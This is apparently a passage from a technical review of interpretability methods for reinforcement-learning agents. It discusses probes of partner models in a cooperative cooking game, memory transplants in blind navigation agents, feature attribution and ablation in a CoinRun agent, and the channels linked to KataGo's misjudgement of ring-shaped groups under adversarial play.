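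This is good evidence that the agent adapts without having its memory reset. It is weaker evidence that the agent models its partner, since it might follow a simpler rule of giving the partner the other task whenever soup stops arriving. That rule requires some memory of recent progress but no record of each partner's skills. Testing partners that are slow at both tasks could help separate the two explanations, because an agent with the simpler rule might keep reassigning them. The movement on the map is also ambiguous, because it could reflect either the change of partner or the change in the partner's task.

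The third experiment used "blind" agents, which observed only their own position, orientation and held item. Their partners prepared ingredients with 0 to 100 per cent random behaviour. Blind recurrent agents trained with diverse partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for blind agents without memory.

Mon-Williams and colleagues describe this as partner modelling too, but soup counts can't establish that. An agent that learned to do most of the work itself, whoever the partner was, could also beat one that depended on a particular partner. Showing that the agent takes over more of the work when its partner is erratic would be more informative. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) makes a similar point about language models: better play shows that a model adapts, but not that it tracks its opponent's hidden state. In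 one of its experiments, a language model trained to write out the opponent's state along with a prediction had a mean squared error 0.088 higher than one trained to give only the prediction. That result comes from a single training run.

### Does the probe detect a model of the partner?

The researchers split the data by starting state, so the same 46 partners appear in the probe's training and test sets. In each layout, the probe is trained on 736 episodes and tested on 184 others. It could therefore succeed by identifying individual partners and matching each one to a memorised speed. A linear probe with 128 inputs has enough capacity for this, because it can fit any labelling of up to 129 points in general position and there are only 46 partners.

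*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this kind of memorisation in language research. It gave each word a random label, which the probe could learn only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The equivalent here would be to give each of the 46 partners a random "speed" and keep it the same in training and test. If the probe did almost as well on those labels, its accuracy on the real speeds would be little evidence that the activations encode speed. A simpler remedy is to leave some combinations of speeds out of the probe's training set.

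The baseline is also too easy to beat. Random numbers contain no information about the episode, so a probe trained on them can only guess. An untrained network in the same kitchen would be a stricter comparison, as it was for the gripper agents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies that use one, and *Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) had already used one for an agent that hides from a seeker. A probe could tell whether the agent was visible to the seeker with 75 per cent accuracy from the trained network and 64 per cent from an untrained one, so most of the accuracy did not depend on training the agent.

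The most serious difficulty is that a fast partner changes the agent's own situation. The pot fills sooner, more soups are ready, and the agent spends its time in different parts of the kitchen. A hidden state that records any of this will also reveal the partner's speed.

Averaging over time makes this worse. Suppose one unit has the value 1 whenever the pot is full and 0 otherwise, and remembers nothing. At any single moment, its value is weak evidence about the partner. But if the pot is full for 60 of the first 100 time steps with a fast partner and for 20 with a slow one, the unit's averages are 0.6 and 0.2, and a probe can easily tell the two partners apart. The probe would succeed because the averaging accumulated evidence about the partner, even though the agent had not. It would help to train one probe on only the hidden state at time t and another directly on the averaged observations,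 without the agent's network in between. Averaged activations from the study's own memoryless agent would be another useful comparison.

The choice of baseline affects how much a probe result means. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained an agent to play Indian rummy and used a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards its opponent held. No game appeared in both the training and test sets. The probe's 13 most likely cards included 47.2 per cent of the opponent's hand, compared with 37.3 per cent for a baseline that treated all unseen cards as equally likely. Mohan concludes that the network models the opponent's hand. But the agent's observation includes the cards the opponent has picked up from the open pile, and any of these that the opponent hasn't discarded must still be in its hand. The baseline ignores this information. Training a probe on the raw observation would test whether the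 network adds anything to it.

### Transplanting the memory

Even with these controls, an intervention would be needed to show that the cooking agent uses the information a probe can read from its activations. For future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting a new episode with the final hidden state from an earlier one and comparing the agent with a copy that starts with an empty memory.

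The idea for their blind cooks came from a study that did transplant memories, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house while sensing only their own movement. The agents reached the goal in 95 per cent of episodes, largely by following walls. After each trip, the researchers gave the agent's final memory to a second agent at the starting point. The second agent took shortcuts past the first agent's detours. Its path efficiency, which counts failed trips as zero, was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent. The second agent did about 13 percentage points worse with an empty memory or with one that an untrained network had produced along the same path, so the gain came from something the first agent had learned to store.

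A separate network could also draw a floor plan from the memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained network. The transplant is stronger evidence because it shows that the information helps an agent navigate. But the second agent had trained specifically to use such memories, so the experiment doesn't show how the first agent used its own.

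Researchers could directly test whether the cooking agent uses a stored estimate of its partner's skill. They could save the hidden state after an episode with a partner that is fast at ingredients, then insert it into the same frozen agent at the start of an episode with a partner that is fast at serving. If the agent relies on a stored estimate, it should at first assign the new partner to ingredients and then correct itself. If the state is inserted before another episode with the original partner, the agent should make good assignments from the start. The hidden state may also encode where the agent was standing and what was in the pot, so a hidden state from the same stage of cooking with a different partner is a better comparison than an empty one.

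A more precise alternative is to change only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. For a probe φ(h) = w · h + b that estimates speed as a single number, the smallest change that makes it read a new speed y is

h′ = h + (y − φ(h)) w / ‖w‖².

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* treats this as a test of steerability, a stronger property than what the paper calls weak decodability. Weak decodability means only that a probe works on new data from the same distribution. The cooking study establishes weak decodability.

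A probe can predict a partner's behavior from an agent's hidden state even when changing that state along the probe's direction barely affects what the agent does. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a small experiment published as a blog post in 2026, trained two agents to reach different goals through three corridors without colliding. A probe on one agent's hidden state predicted the other agent's corridor with an F1 score, which takes both misses and false alarms into account, of 0.344 at the first step, about chance level, and 0.903 five steps later. But adding the probe's direction to the hidden state hardly changed the agent's route. The probe's direction shifted the action probabilities more than a random direction for only one of the three corridors, and only 1.35 times as much. The two agents also shared their weights, so each may have anticipated the other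 partly because they were the same network.

That result doesn't prove that the agent ignored its partner's goal, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose two uncorrelated units predict a feature equally well. Unit 1 has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the feature, while unit 2 has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.005. An ordinary least-squares probe divides each unit's covariance by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 50, so the probe's direction points almost entirely along unit 2. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, divides by the variance plus a constant λ. With λ = 0.01, both weights are about 0.495.

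*Pretty Linear Liars* found that ordinary probes decoded the feature but failed when used to change the network's output. Ridge probes selected by their effect on the output mostly worked. Similarly, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features with the largest probe weights in language models had little effect on behaviour. Mon-Williams and colleagues mention no penalty on their probe's weights, so its direction might not be a reliable guide for editing the hidden state. A transplant avoids this problem because it moves all 128 numbers at once.

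### Capture the Flag

Researchers had probed agents for facts about other players before the cooking study. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two. Each agent saw only the screen and had a recurrent network with additional memory. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate, and applied them to the past, present and future to get 200 features. They trained a linear probe for each feature on 4.5 million game situations and tested it on held-out episodes.

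One feature was whether both flags were away from their bases. The probe had a 91 per cent chance of ranking a situation where this was true above one where it was false, compared with 70 per cent for a probe of an agent trained by simple self-play. Information about the agent's own base became readable first, then information about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later information about tagging opponents and about the teammate.

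Jaderberg and colleagues also found single neurons that tracked the flags, including one that was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. After about 45,000 training games, information about whether the teammate had the flag was spread over many units. By about 200,000 games, it could be read from one neuron. A single neuron is a convenient target for an intervention, but the published analyses read these neurons without silencing them. The researchers defined "knowledge" as anything a linear probe could read accurately, so their results concern only what the hidden state encodes.

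*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) tested agents that had to spread out over several spots. A linear decoder could predict from one agent's hidden layers where the others would end up. But when the researchers replaced some agents with others that had fixed goals, the remaining agents coordinated poorly, because each had come to prefer certain spots. The decoder's predictions may therefore have reflected the habits of a familiar team as well as the intentions of its members.

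### When agents come to represent others

An agent may represent its partner because it can influence that partner, or because the agent itself is weak. Mon-Williams and colleagues noticed that a faster cook learned to disregard its partner. Chen and colleagues had already studied the same question more systematically by training seven hiders under different conditions. The table shows the average number of time steps each hider survived, out of 1,000, and how accurately a probe predicted whether the seeker could see the hider.

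| Hider | Survival | Trained network | Untrained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 75% | 64% | 11 |
| Faster | 526 | 78% | 60% | 18 |
| Faster, with a reward for staying out of sight | 406 | 63% | 60% | 3 |
| Reward for staying out of sight | 236 | 95% | 66% | 29 |
| Unpredictable seeker | 277 | 95% | 65% | 30 |
| Unpredictable seeker and maps | 291 | 95% | 71% | 24 |
| Slower | 73 | 81% | 69% | 12 |

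Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage produces the best representations, because a strong agent doesn't need them and a very weak one learns little. The three hiders with the best probe results survived for intermediate lengths of time. But seven agents is a small sample for fitting a curve, and the faster hider fits poorly, since it survived longest but its probe accuracy improved more with training than the basic hider's. The conditions also differed in ways other than the agent's strength. For example, an unpredictable seeker may be more worth watching.

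Uncertainty about who the other player is may matter as well. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Half of an agent's opponents were other learning agents. The rest followed fixed strategies, each with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. The learning agents weren't told whom they were playing, but they learned to work out their opponent's strategy during the 100 rounds of an episode, and to cooperate with each other. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting.

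This suggests that agents learn to identify their opponents when opponents vary and nothing else reveals who they are. The evidence is behavioural, and telling an agent its opponent's strategy also changes what it learns in other ways. A natural next step would be to probe the memories of agents that are told the strategy and agents that are not.

An opponent model can also help an agent learn without guiding it afterwards. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained agents to compete for food in fog. They gave the agents a separate module that predicts where an opponent is heading and passes the prediction to the policy as a map. Because they had built this module in, they could blank its output after training and measure the effect. Where food was densely packed, the agents kept their advantage over ordinary agents even with the prediction blanked, so the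 module had mainly made training more stable. Where food was scattered, the agents relied on the prediction during play, but less so as the fog thinned and they could see more for themselves.

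## A platform-game agent and the variety of its training levels

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level. It has no partner or opponent to represent, but the game generates each level at random, so the agent meets the same few kinds of object in new arrangements. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that one feature in such an agent's network responded to buzzsaws. When they removed that feature, the agent failed because of buzzsaws about 34 times as often. They also trained agents on fixed sets of levels and found few interpretable features in agents trained on only a few hundred levels.

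The network has no memory. At each time step it receives one 64-by-64-pixel image, in which the shades of two small squares show the agent's speed. The policy and the critic share every layer except the last. The only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so the critic's estimate V is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, slightly discounted for time.

### Dividing up the value estimate

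Hilton and colleagues wanted to know which objects in a frame raised or lowered V. They worked mainly with the third of five convolutional layers, where interpretable features were easiest to find. If A(x) is that layer's activations for the image x, and F is the rest of the network up to the critic's output, then V(x) = F(A(x)). Attribution divides this estimate among the activations.

A simple way to do so is to multiply each activation by its gradient, which measures how much the estimate would change if the activation rose slightly. This goes wrong where an effect has levelled off. Suppose a single activation a affects the estimate through F(a) = min(a, 1), and a = 3. A slightly higher value makes no difference, so the gradient is 0 and the activation gets no credit, even though the estimate would drop from 1 to 0 without it. The researchers instead used integrated gradients, which averages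 the gradient while all activations grow from zero to their actual values:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The attributions always add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and what it would be if the whole layer were at zero.

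The layer has 32 channels, too many to follow through a whole game. To reduce them, the researchers put the attributions from a few thousand frames into a matrix X, with a row for each location in each frame and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates X as the product of two smaller matrices that have no negative entries, X ≈ WH. Each row of H is a feature, a weighted combination of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each location. Because attributions can be negative, the researchers first split them into positive and negative parts and stacked the two.

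The researchers named each feature by looking at the image patches where it was strongest. When they used four features, one responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to both the agent and enemies moving right. Such names can be incomplete. For example, a feature that responded to coins also responded to the speed square in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed.

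Most features were close to single channels. Later work on game agents has tried sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. These may not improve much on single channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle and found that individual channels contained every interpretable feature the autoencoder had found. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, also found interpretable features in an agent trained on a simple task, and noted that there was little such research outside language models.

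### Tracing failures and false detections

The researchers overlaid the features in different colours on video of the game and went through some of the agent's rare failures step by step. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, already in mid-air, drifted too far right to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was aiming for moved out of view during the jump. An agent with no memory can't allow for something it no longer sees, so these explanations are plausible. But the researchers selected the cases, and the video alone would suggest much the same explanations.

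To find errors in the critic, they searched for time steps with an unusual advantage, a measure of how much better an action turned out than the critic had expected:

Âₜ = Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ δₜ₊ₖ, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ), γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95.

If V jumps from 0.95 to 0.98 for one frame and then returns, for example, δ is about 0.03 and then about −0.03. The researchers found exactly such a jump and traced it to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that the network had mistaken for a coin. In another frame, V fell from 0.94 to 0.85, apparently because the network mistook the crouching, grey-blue agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

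The buzzsaw explanation is uncertain. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, and Hilton and colleagues report that most features had both large positive and large negative attributions, for which they had no good explanation. A better test would have been a minimal pair of frames differing only in the agent's colour, which the game already varies. This would have shown whether V recovered when the colour changed.

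### Making the agent blind to a hazard

The researchers did test their interpretation of two features by removing them from the network. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the weights K of the next layer by a projection matrix:

K′ = KP, where P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖².

The feature still appears in the third layer's activations, but since Pv = 0, the next layer no longer receives anything along the feature's direction v. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by the object it hit.

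| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit serves as a control for the other. If removing any feature made the agent play worse overall, each edit should have increased both kinds of failure, but they didn't. The one side effect is the rise in collisions with enemies moving right. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can turn around, so the agent may have failed to see an enemy approaching from the right and hit it after it turned.

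The results also show that the policy uses these features. That was not guaranteed, because the researchers found them through the critic's estimate, which isn't used to choose actions.

The last row shows that the edit only partly removed the agent's ability to detect buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised failures by 31.83 percentage points, while removing the feature raised them by 12.39, or 39 per cent as much. Repeating the edit increased that share to about 50 per cent at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found.

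### Explanations that fail when the scene changes

At the time, researchers had tested few explanations of this kind. They mostly relied on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) used these maps to show what strong agents attend to and whether they act for the right reasons. Their method blurs one region of the screen at a time and measures how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on saliency maps. The papers reported further experiments for only three of them.

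Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game. In Breakout, the gap in the bricks is often salient, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the gap should remain salient wherever it is. But its saliency weakened when the researchers moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts but hardly affected the saliency of the score. The third explanation was that enemies become more salient as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. But moving the enemies closer or further away had practically no effect on their saliency.

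Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them. The maps may still have been accurate, at least in Breakout. If the agent was responding to a gap in one particular place, the map was right about that, and the people looking at it added the general idea of "aiming at tunnels".

The editing experiment answers this criticism for two features. It tested a prediction that could have failed, that the agent would hit one kind of hazard more often and the others no more than before. The experiment doesn't validate the explanations of single frames, such as the one about the false coin.

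The researchers also did not remove the coin feature, which matters because a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If V should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 point for each object, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions work equally well until someone moves the coin. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) moved it, agents trained on ordinary levels typically ignored the coin and ran to the end. Neel Nanda later listed predicting this failure with the CoinRun tools as an open problem in *200 COP in MI Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*.

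### Training on fewer levels

The third layer detects objects, and CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. Earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised combinations of colours, and the game has only a handful of visual patterns. Later layers contained mixtures that were hard to interpret, and the game has only a few simple rules. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, which says that a network usually develops interpretable features for one aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if that aspect varies enough during training. A network can rely on memorisation when there is little variety, but more variety usually makes general features necessary, provided they matter for the task.

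To test this, they trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels an agent had trained on, judged whether each of eight features per agent consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on V made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for interpretability, over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
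|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels, so the differences don't reflect a failure to learn. The overall trend is large, but the individual scores are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75 per cent. The researchers could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because V rose more smoothly in agents that had memorised their levels. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

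The scoring rule also partly determines the result. A feature lost marks if it linked V to a background object, since background objects shouldn't matter. But an agent that has memorised 100 levels can use a particular background object as a landmark to judge how far it has to go. A person could understand such a feature and still have to mark it down. The experiment may therefore show only that variety produces features that make sense for the game in general, not that it produces features people can understand.

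Another result complicates the hypothesis. The researchers tried to generate images that strongly activate a given unit. This technique works well for networks trained on photographs, but here it produced only clouds of colour. Adding variety to the training with randomly generated graphics or noise didn't help. The researchers suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the agent to cope with it. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless researchers can measure beforehand which variety the task requires the agent to handle.

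### Later evidence

The link between variety and memorisation now has a firmer basis than the link with interpretability. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how much better an agent can do on its training levels than on levels in general:

gap in return ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|).

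Here |L| is the number of training levels, and I(Z; L) is the mutual information between the policy's representation and the level, meaning how much the activations reveal about which level the agent is in. Returns must lie between −D/2 and D/2, so D = 2 is enough for a reward of 1. The mutual information can't exceed ln |L|, so the gap is at most √(8 × 4.61 / 100) = 0.61 for 100 levels and √(8 × 9.21 / 10,000) = 0.09 for 10,000. In the CoinRun experiment, the gaps in completion rates were 0.37 and 0.02.

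Garcin and colleagues also compared agents whose policy and critic shared a representation with agents whose policy and critic had separate ones. The separate critic's representation contained 35 per cent more information about the training level than the shared one, and the separate policy's contained 20 per cent less. An interface based on the critic, like the one for CoinRun, may therefore highlight memorised features that matter less to the policy.

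Toy networks that compress 10,000 possible features into two numbers provide some indirect support for the hypothesis. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found that when such networks had few training examples, they stored the individual examples in a neat arrangement, while the features looked jumbled. With many examples, the pattern reversed. In a follow-up by Adam Jermyn, general features appeared once each had occurred about ten times in the data.

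But more data doesn't always make networks easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more strongly. Across nine image networks and more than 130,000 answers, units from networks trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than those from networks trained on about a million. This is evidence against the idea that more variety always makes networks easier to interpret. Variety could still help up to a threshold, since even a million photographs may be past the equivalent of the point where the CoinRun scores levelled off.

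In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), however, more variety made information harder to read from the agents' networks. The agents solved sliding puzzles made from a pool of images, and linear probes tested how much their networks encoded about the puzzle. For one training method, probe accuracy fell from 94 to 75 per cent when the pool grew from five images to ten. The agents also learned more slowly with larger pools, so they may not have mastered the extra images. The hypothesis presumably applies only to agents that have learned to handle the variety they meet.

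Variety may also matter less for models that start with some ability. *Witness* (2026) trained a model on fixed sets of puzzle levels, some of which it could already solve, and the model's gains carried over to unseen levels with the same rules. Those gains were in performance, which doesn't guarantee interpretable features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used different methods and data to train language models to show the same unusual behaviour equally strongly, and found that the models still differed widely in how easy they were to interpret. Network design matters too, since Hilton and colleagues found that using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 concentrated the object features in one layer.

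### A shortcut that is sometimes open

The CoinRun study changed the number of levels, which changes many things at once. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied a single feature of a simple maze. The agent had to reach an invisible goal at the end of a corridor, either by a long route or through a shortcut. A pink wall blocked the shortcut in some episodes and was absent in the others. Each agent trained with a fixed probability p that the shortcut would be open. All the agents learned the long route quickly. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 took an open shortcut about half the time, while those with p of 0.3 or more nearly always took it.

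The researchers recorded the 64 units of the recurrent layer at 36 points in training, each time in the same 100 test episodes. To measure a unit's response to the pink wall, they compared maps of its average activation across the maze with the shortcut open and with it closed. Early in training, the agents that saw the wall most often had the strongest responses. Later the order reversed as agents with a high p learned to use the shortcut. Seeing the wall often evidently mattered less than having a use for the information, just as a cook that can't assign its partner's tasks has less reason to track the partner's speed.

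Liu and Borisyuk also compared activations from before the agent entered the corridor, according to whether it then took the shortcut or the long route. They paired each activation vector u in the smaller set with a different vector v in the other, so as to minimise the total distance, and calculated

W = Σ ‖u − v‖ / (N · D),

where N is the number of pairs and D is the largest distance between any two activation vectors. W rose during training along with shortcut use. But a skilled agent takes the long route mainly when the pink wall is there, so the two sets might differ only because the agent saw different things. Restricting the comparison to episodes with an open shortcut didn't remove the trend.

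The researchers then recorded the actions of one agent that took the shortcut about 60 per cent of the time, and made every other agent repeat them. All the networks therefore received identical observations, a control that the cooking study lacked. W still rose with training, so the networks had learned to distinguish the routes better. However, the differences between agents with different p shrank or disappeared, because much of the apparent effect of the training environment on the activations had come from the agents' behaviour.

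Liu and Borisyuk interpret the separation as a sign that the network encodes the agent's planned route. This is doubtful because the repeated actions came from another agent and may not have matched what the recorded network would have done. The two routes could also separate if the network stores which way the agent has been turning. The researchers note that forcing an agent off its own policy can weaken or hide some representations, and they suggest silencing units to find which ones affect its behaviour. Units sensitive to the pink wall would be good ones to silence first, since they contributed more than the others to the separation between routes even when the wall was absent.

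## A Go program that misjudges ring-shaped groups

Board games make minimal pairs easy to construct, because researchers can change a single piece and check what else it affects. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used such pairs to study KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any human but loses large groups of stones when they form a ring. Two of the 256 channels in one layer stood out because their activations changed both when the researchers broke the ring and after KataGo had trained on positions with rings. The researchers did not edit these channels, so the channels may cause the mistake or merely reflect it.

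### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

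A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even with perfect play, and dead if its owner can't save it. The surest way to keep a group alive is to give it two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside the group. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone in either one would have no liberties. A group with fewer than two eyes usually has to escape, or capture one of the groups around it before its own liberties run out.

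### How KataGo loses a ring

KataGo combines a convolutional network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Its size is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it evaluates per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, according to Wang and colleagues.

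As in the study of humanoid robots, the researchers trained an adversary against a frozen victim, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million visits. Yet it plays like a novice and loses to human amateurs.

In a typical game, the adversary first places a small group that looks dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the adversary captures the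 ring.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. A person could not have reproduced an exact sequence of moves against an opponent that varies its replies, so KataGo's weakness must involve a general type of position.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't remove the weakness. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, each the last position from which it could still have won. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. The search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges the ring in most of them, a larger search mostly adds more wrong estimates. To compare activations, the researchers therefore switched off the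 search and studied the network alone.

### Four pairs of boards

Wang and colleagues compared boards that contain a complete ring with almost identical boards on which the ring has a gap. They also made a control pair, in which the ring has a gap on both boards.

| Pair | Origin | Change | Status of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constructed by hand | Two adjacent stones change colour | Dead |
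| 2 | Game between a researcher and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead |
| 3 | Based on a game between the adversary and KataGo | One stone moves by one point | Alive |
| Control | Same game as pair 3 | The last stone played moves | Ring already broken |

In the first three pairs, the change doesn't affect which groups are alive, how many liberties they have or which moves are best. The score also stays the same, except in the second pair, where it may change by one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards in each of the first two pairs very differently. This is good evidence that the closed ring causes the mistake, even without looking at the activations.

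Pairs this clean are rare in work on trained agents, but a Go expert can choose a change that completes the ring without altering the tactical situation.

The control pair shows whether an irrelevant move has the same effect on the activations as breaking a ring. The network also receives recent moves as input, so moving the last stone played changes more of the input than moving an older one. This makes the control fairly demanding.

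### Nine versions of the network

The researchers also kept the board fixed and compared versions of the network. From December 2022, after the attack became known, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with rings. Wang and colleagues selected nine checkpoints from the training run, about 250 million training steps apart. The fifth was the network they had attacked, which they called Latest. Only the last two checkpoints had trained on the ring positions.

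These checkpoints come from one continuous training run, so each channel probably has much the same role in all of them. The oldest and newest checkpoints are each about a billion steps from Latest, so if ordinary training explained the differences, both should differ from Latest by roughly the same amount.

For each layer, the researchers calculated

r = maxᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / maxᵢ |bᵢ|,

where bᵢ is the activation of unit i in Latest and aᵢ is the activation of the same unit in another checkpoint. The division is needed because activations grow larger towards the end of the network, so later layers would show larger differences in any case.

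All the checkpoints had similar activations up to about layer 11. After that, the newest checkpoint's activations gradually diverged from the rest. The difference was noticeable by layer 16 and pronounced at layers 21 and 22.

A layer has 256 channels with 361 locations each, or 92,416 activations, and r depends on the single largest difference among them. To check that the result didn't come from a few isolated units, the researchers averaged the differences within each channel before taking the maximum. A difference of 10 at only one location then gives an average of about 0.03, much less than a difference of 1 at every location would. By this measure too, the checkpoints were similar up to about layer 21, where both retrained ones began to differ from the others.

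Wang and colleagues infer that the misjudgement happens in the later layers, perhaps especially around layer 21. This is plausible, but the curves seem to come from one board, the complete ring in the second pair. Retraining might have changed the same layers just as much on boards without rings, and only a comparison on ordinary positions could rule that out. Some delay is also to be expected, because a convolution combines information only from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers before any unit can respond to a large ring being closed.

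### Two channels in layer 26

The researchers then compared individual channels on the second pair's board with the complete ring, subtracting the newest checkpoint's activations from those of Latest. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15 in the researchers' plots. Earlier layers had no comparable differences, except in some channels of layers where the overall change was small.

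When the researchers kept the network fixed and broke the ring, the same two channels stood out in the first two pairs. They also stood out, more faintly, in the third pair, where the group is safe whether or not the ring is complete. Neither channel was unusual in the control pair.

The best evidence in the analysis is that the two comparisons agree. Changing a stone and retraining a network are very different interventions, and either could have affected any of the 256 channels. Both affected the same few, which suggests that those channels are involved in how the network evaluates rings.

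But the channels might respond to something other than the ring itself. In the first two pairs, breaking the ring also changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, so a channel that represented this estimate, or the safety of a large group, would change too. The change covers the whole board and its sign depends on whose turn it is, which both fit a general assessment of the game. KataGo's network can easily spread such an assessment, because its global pooling averages activations over the board and sends the result to every location. The control pair doesn't test this possibility, because moving that stone doesn't affect the state of the game.

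A pair of boards without any ring would help to separate the two readings. A large group would be alive on one board and dead on the other because of a single changed stone. If M4 and K15 changed there too, they would represent the group's safety or the expected result rather than the ring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the channels are fainter in the third pair because the group is alive in any case. That explanation also fits channels that represent safety, since the network's assessment of a group should change less when the group really is safe.

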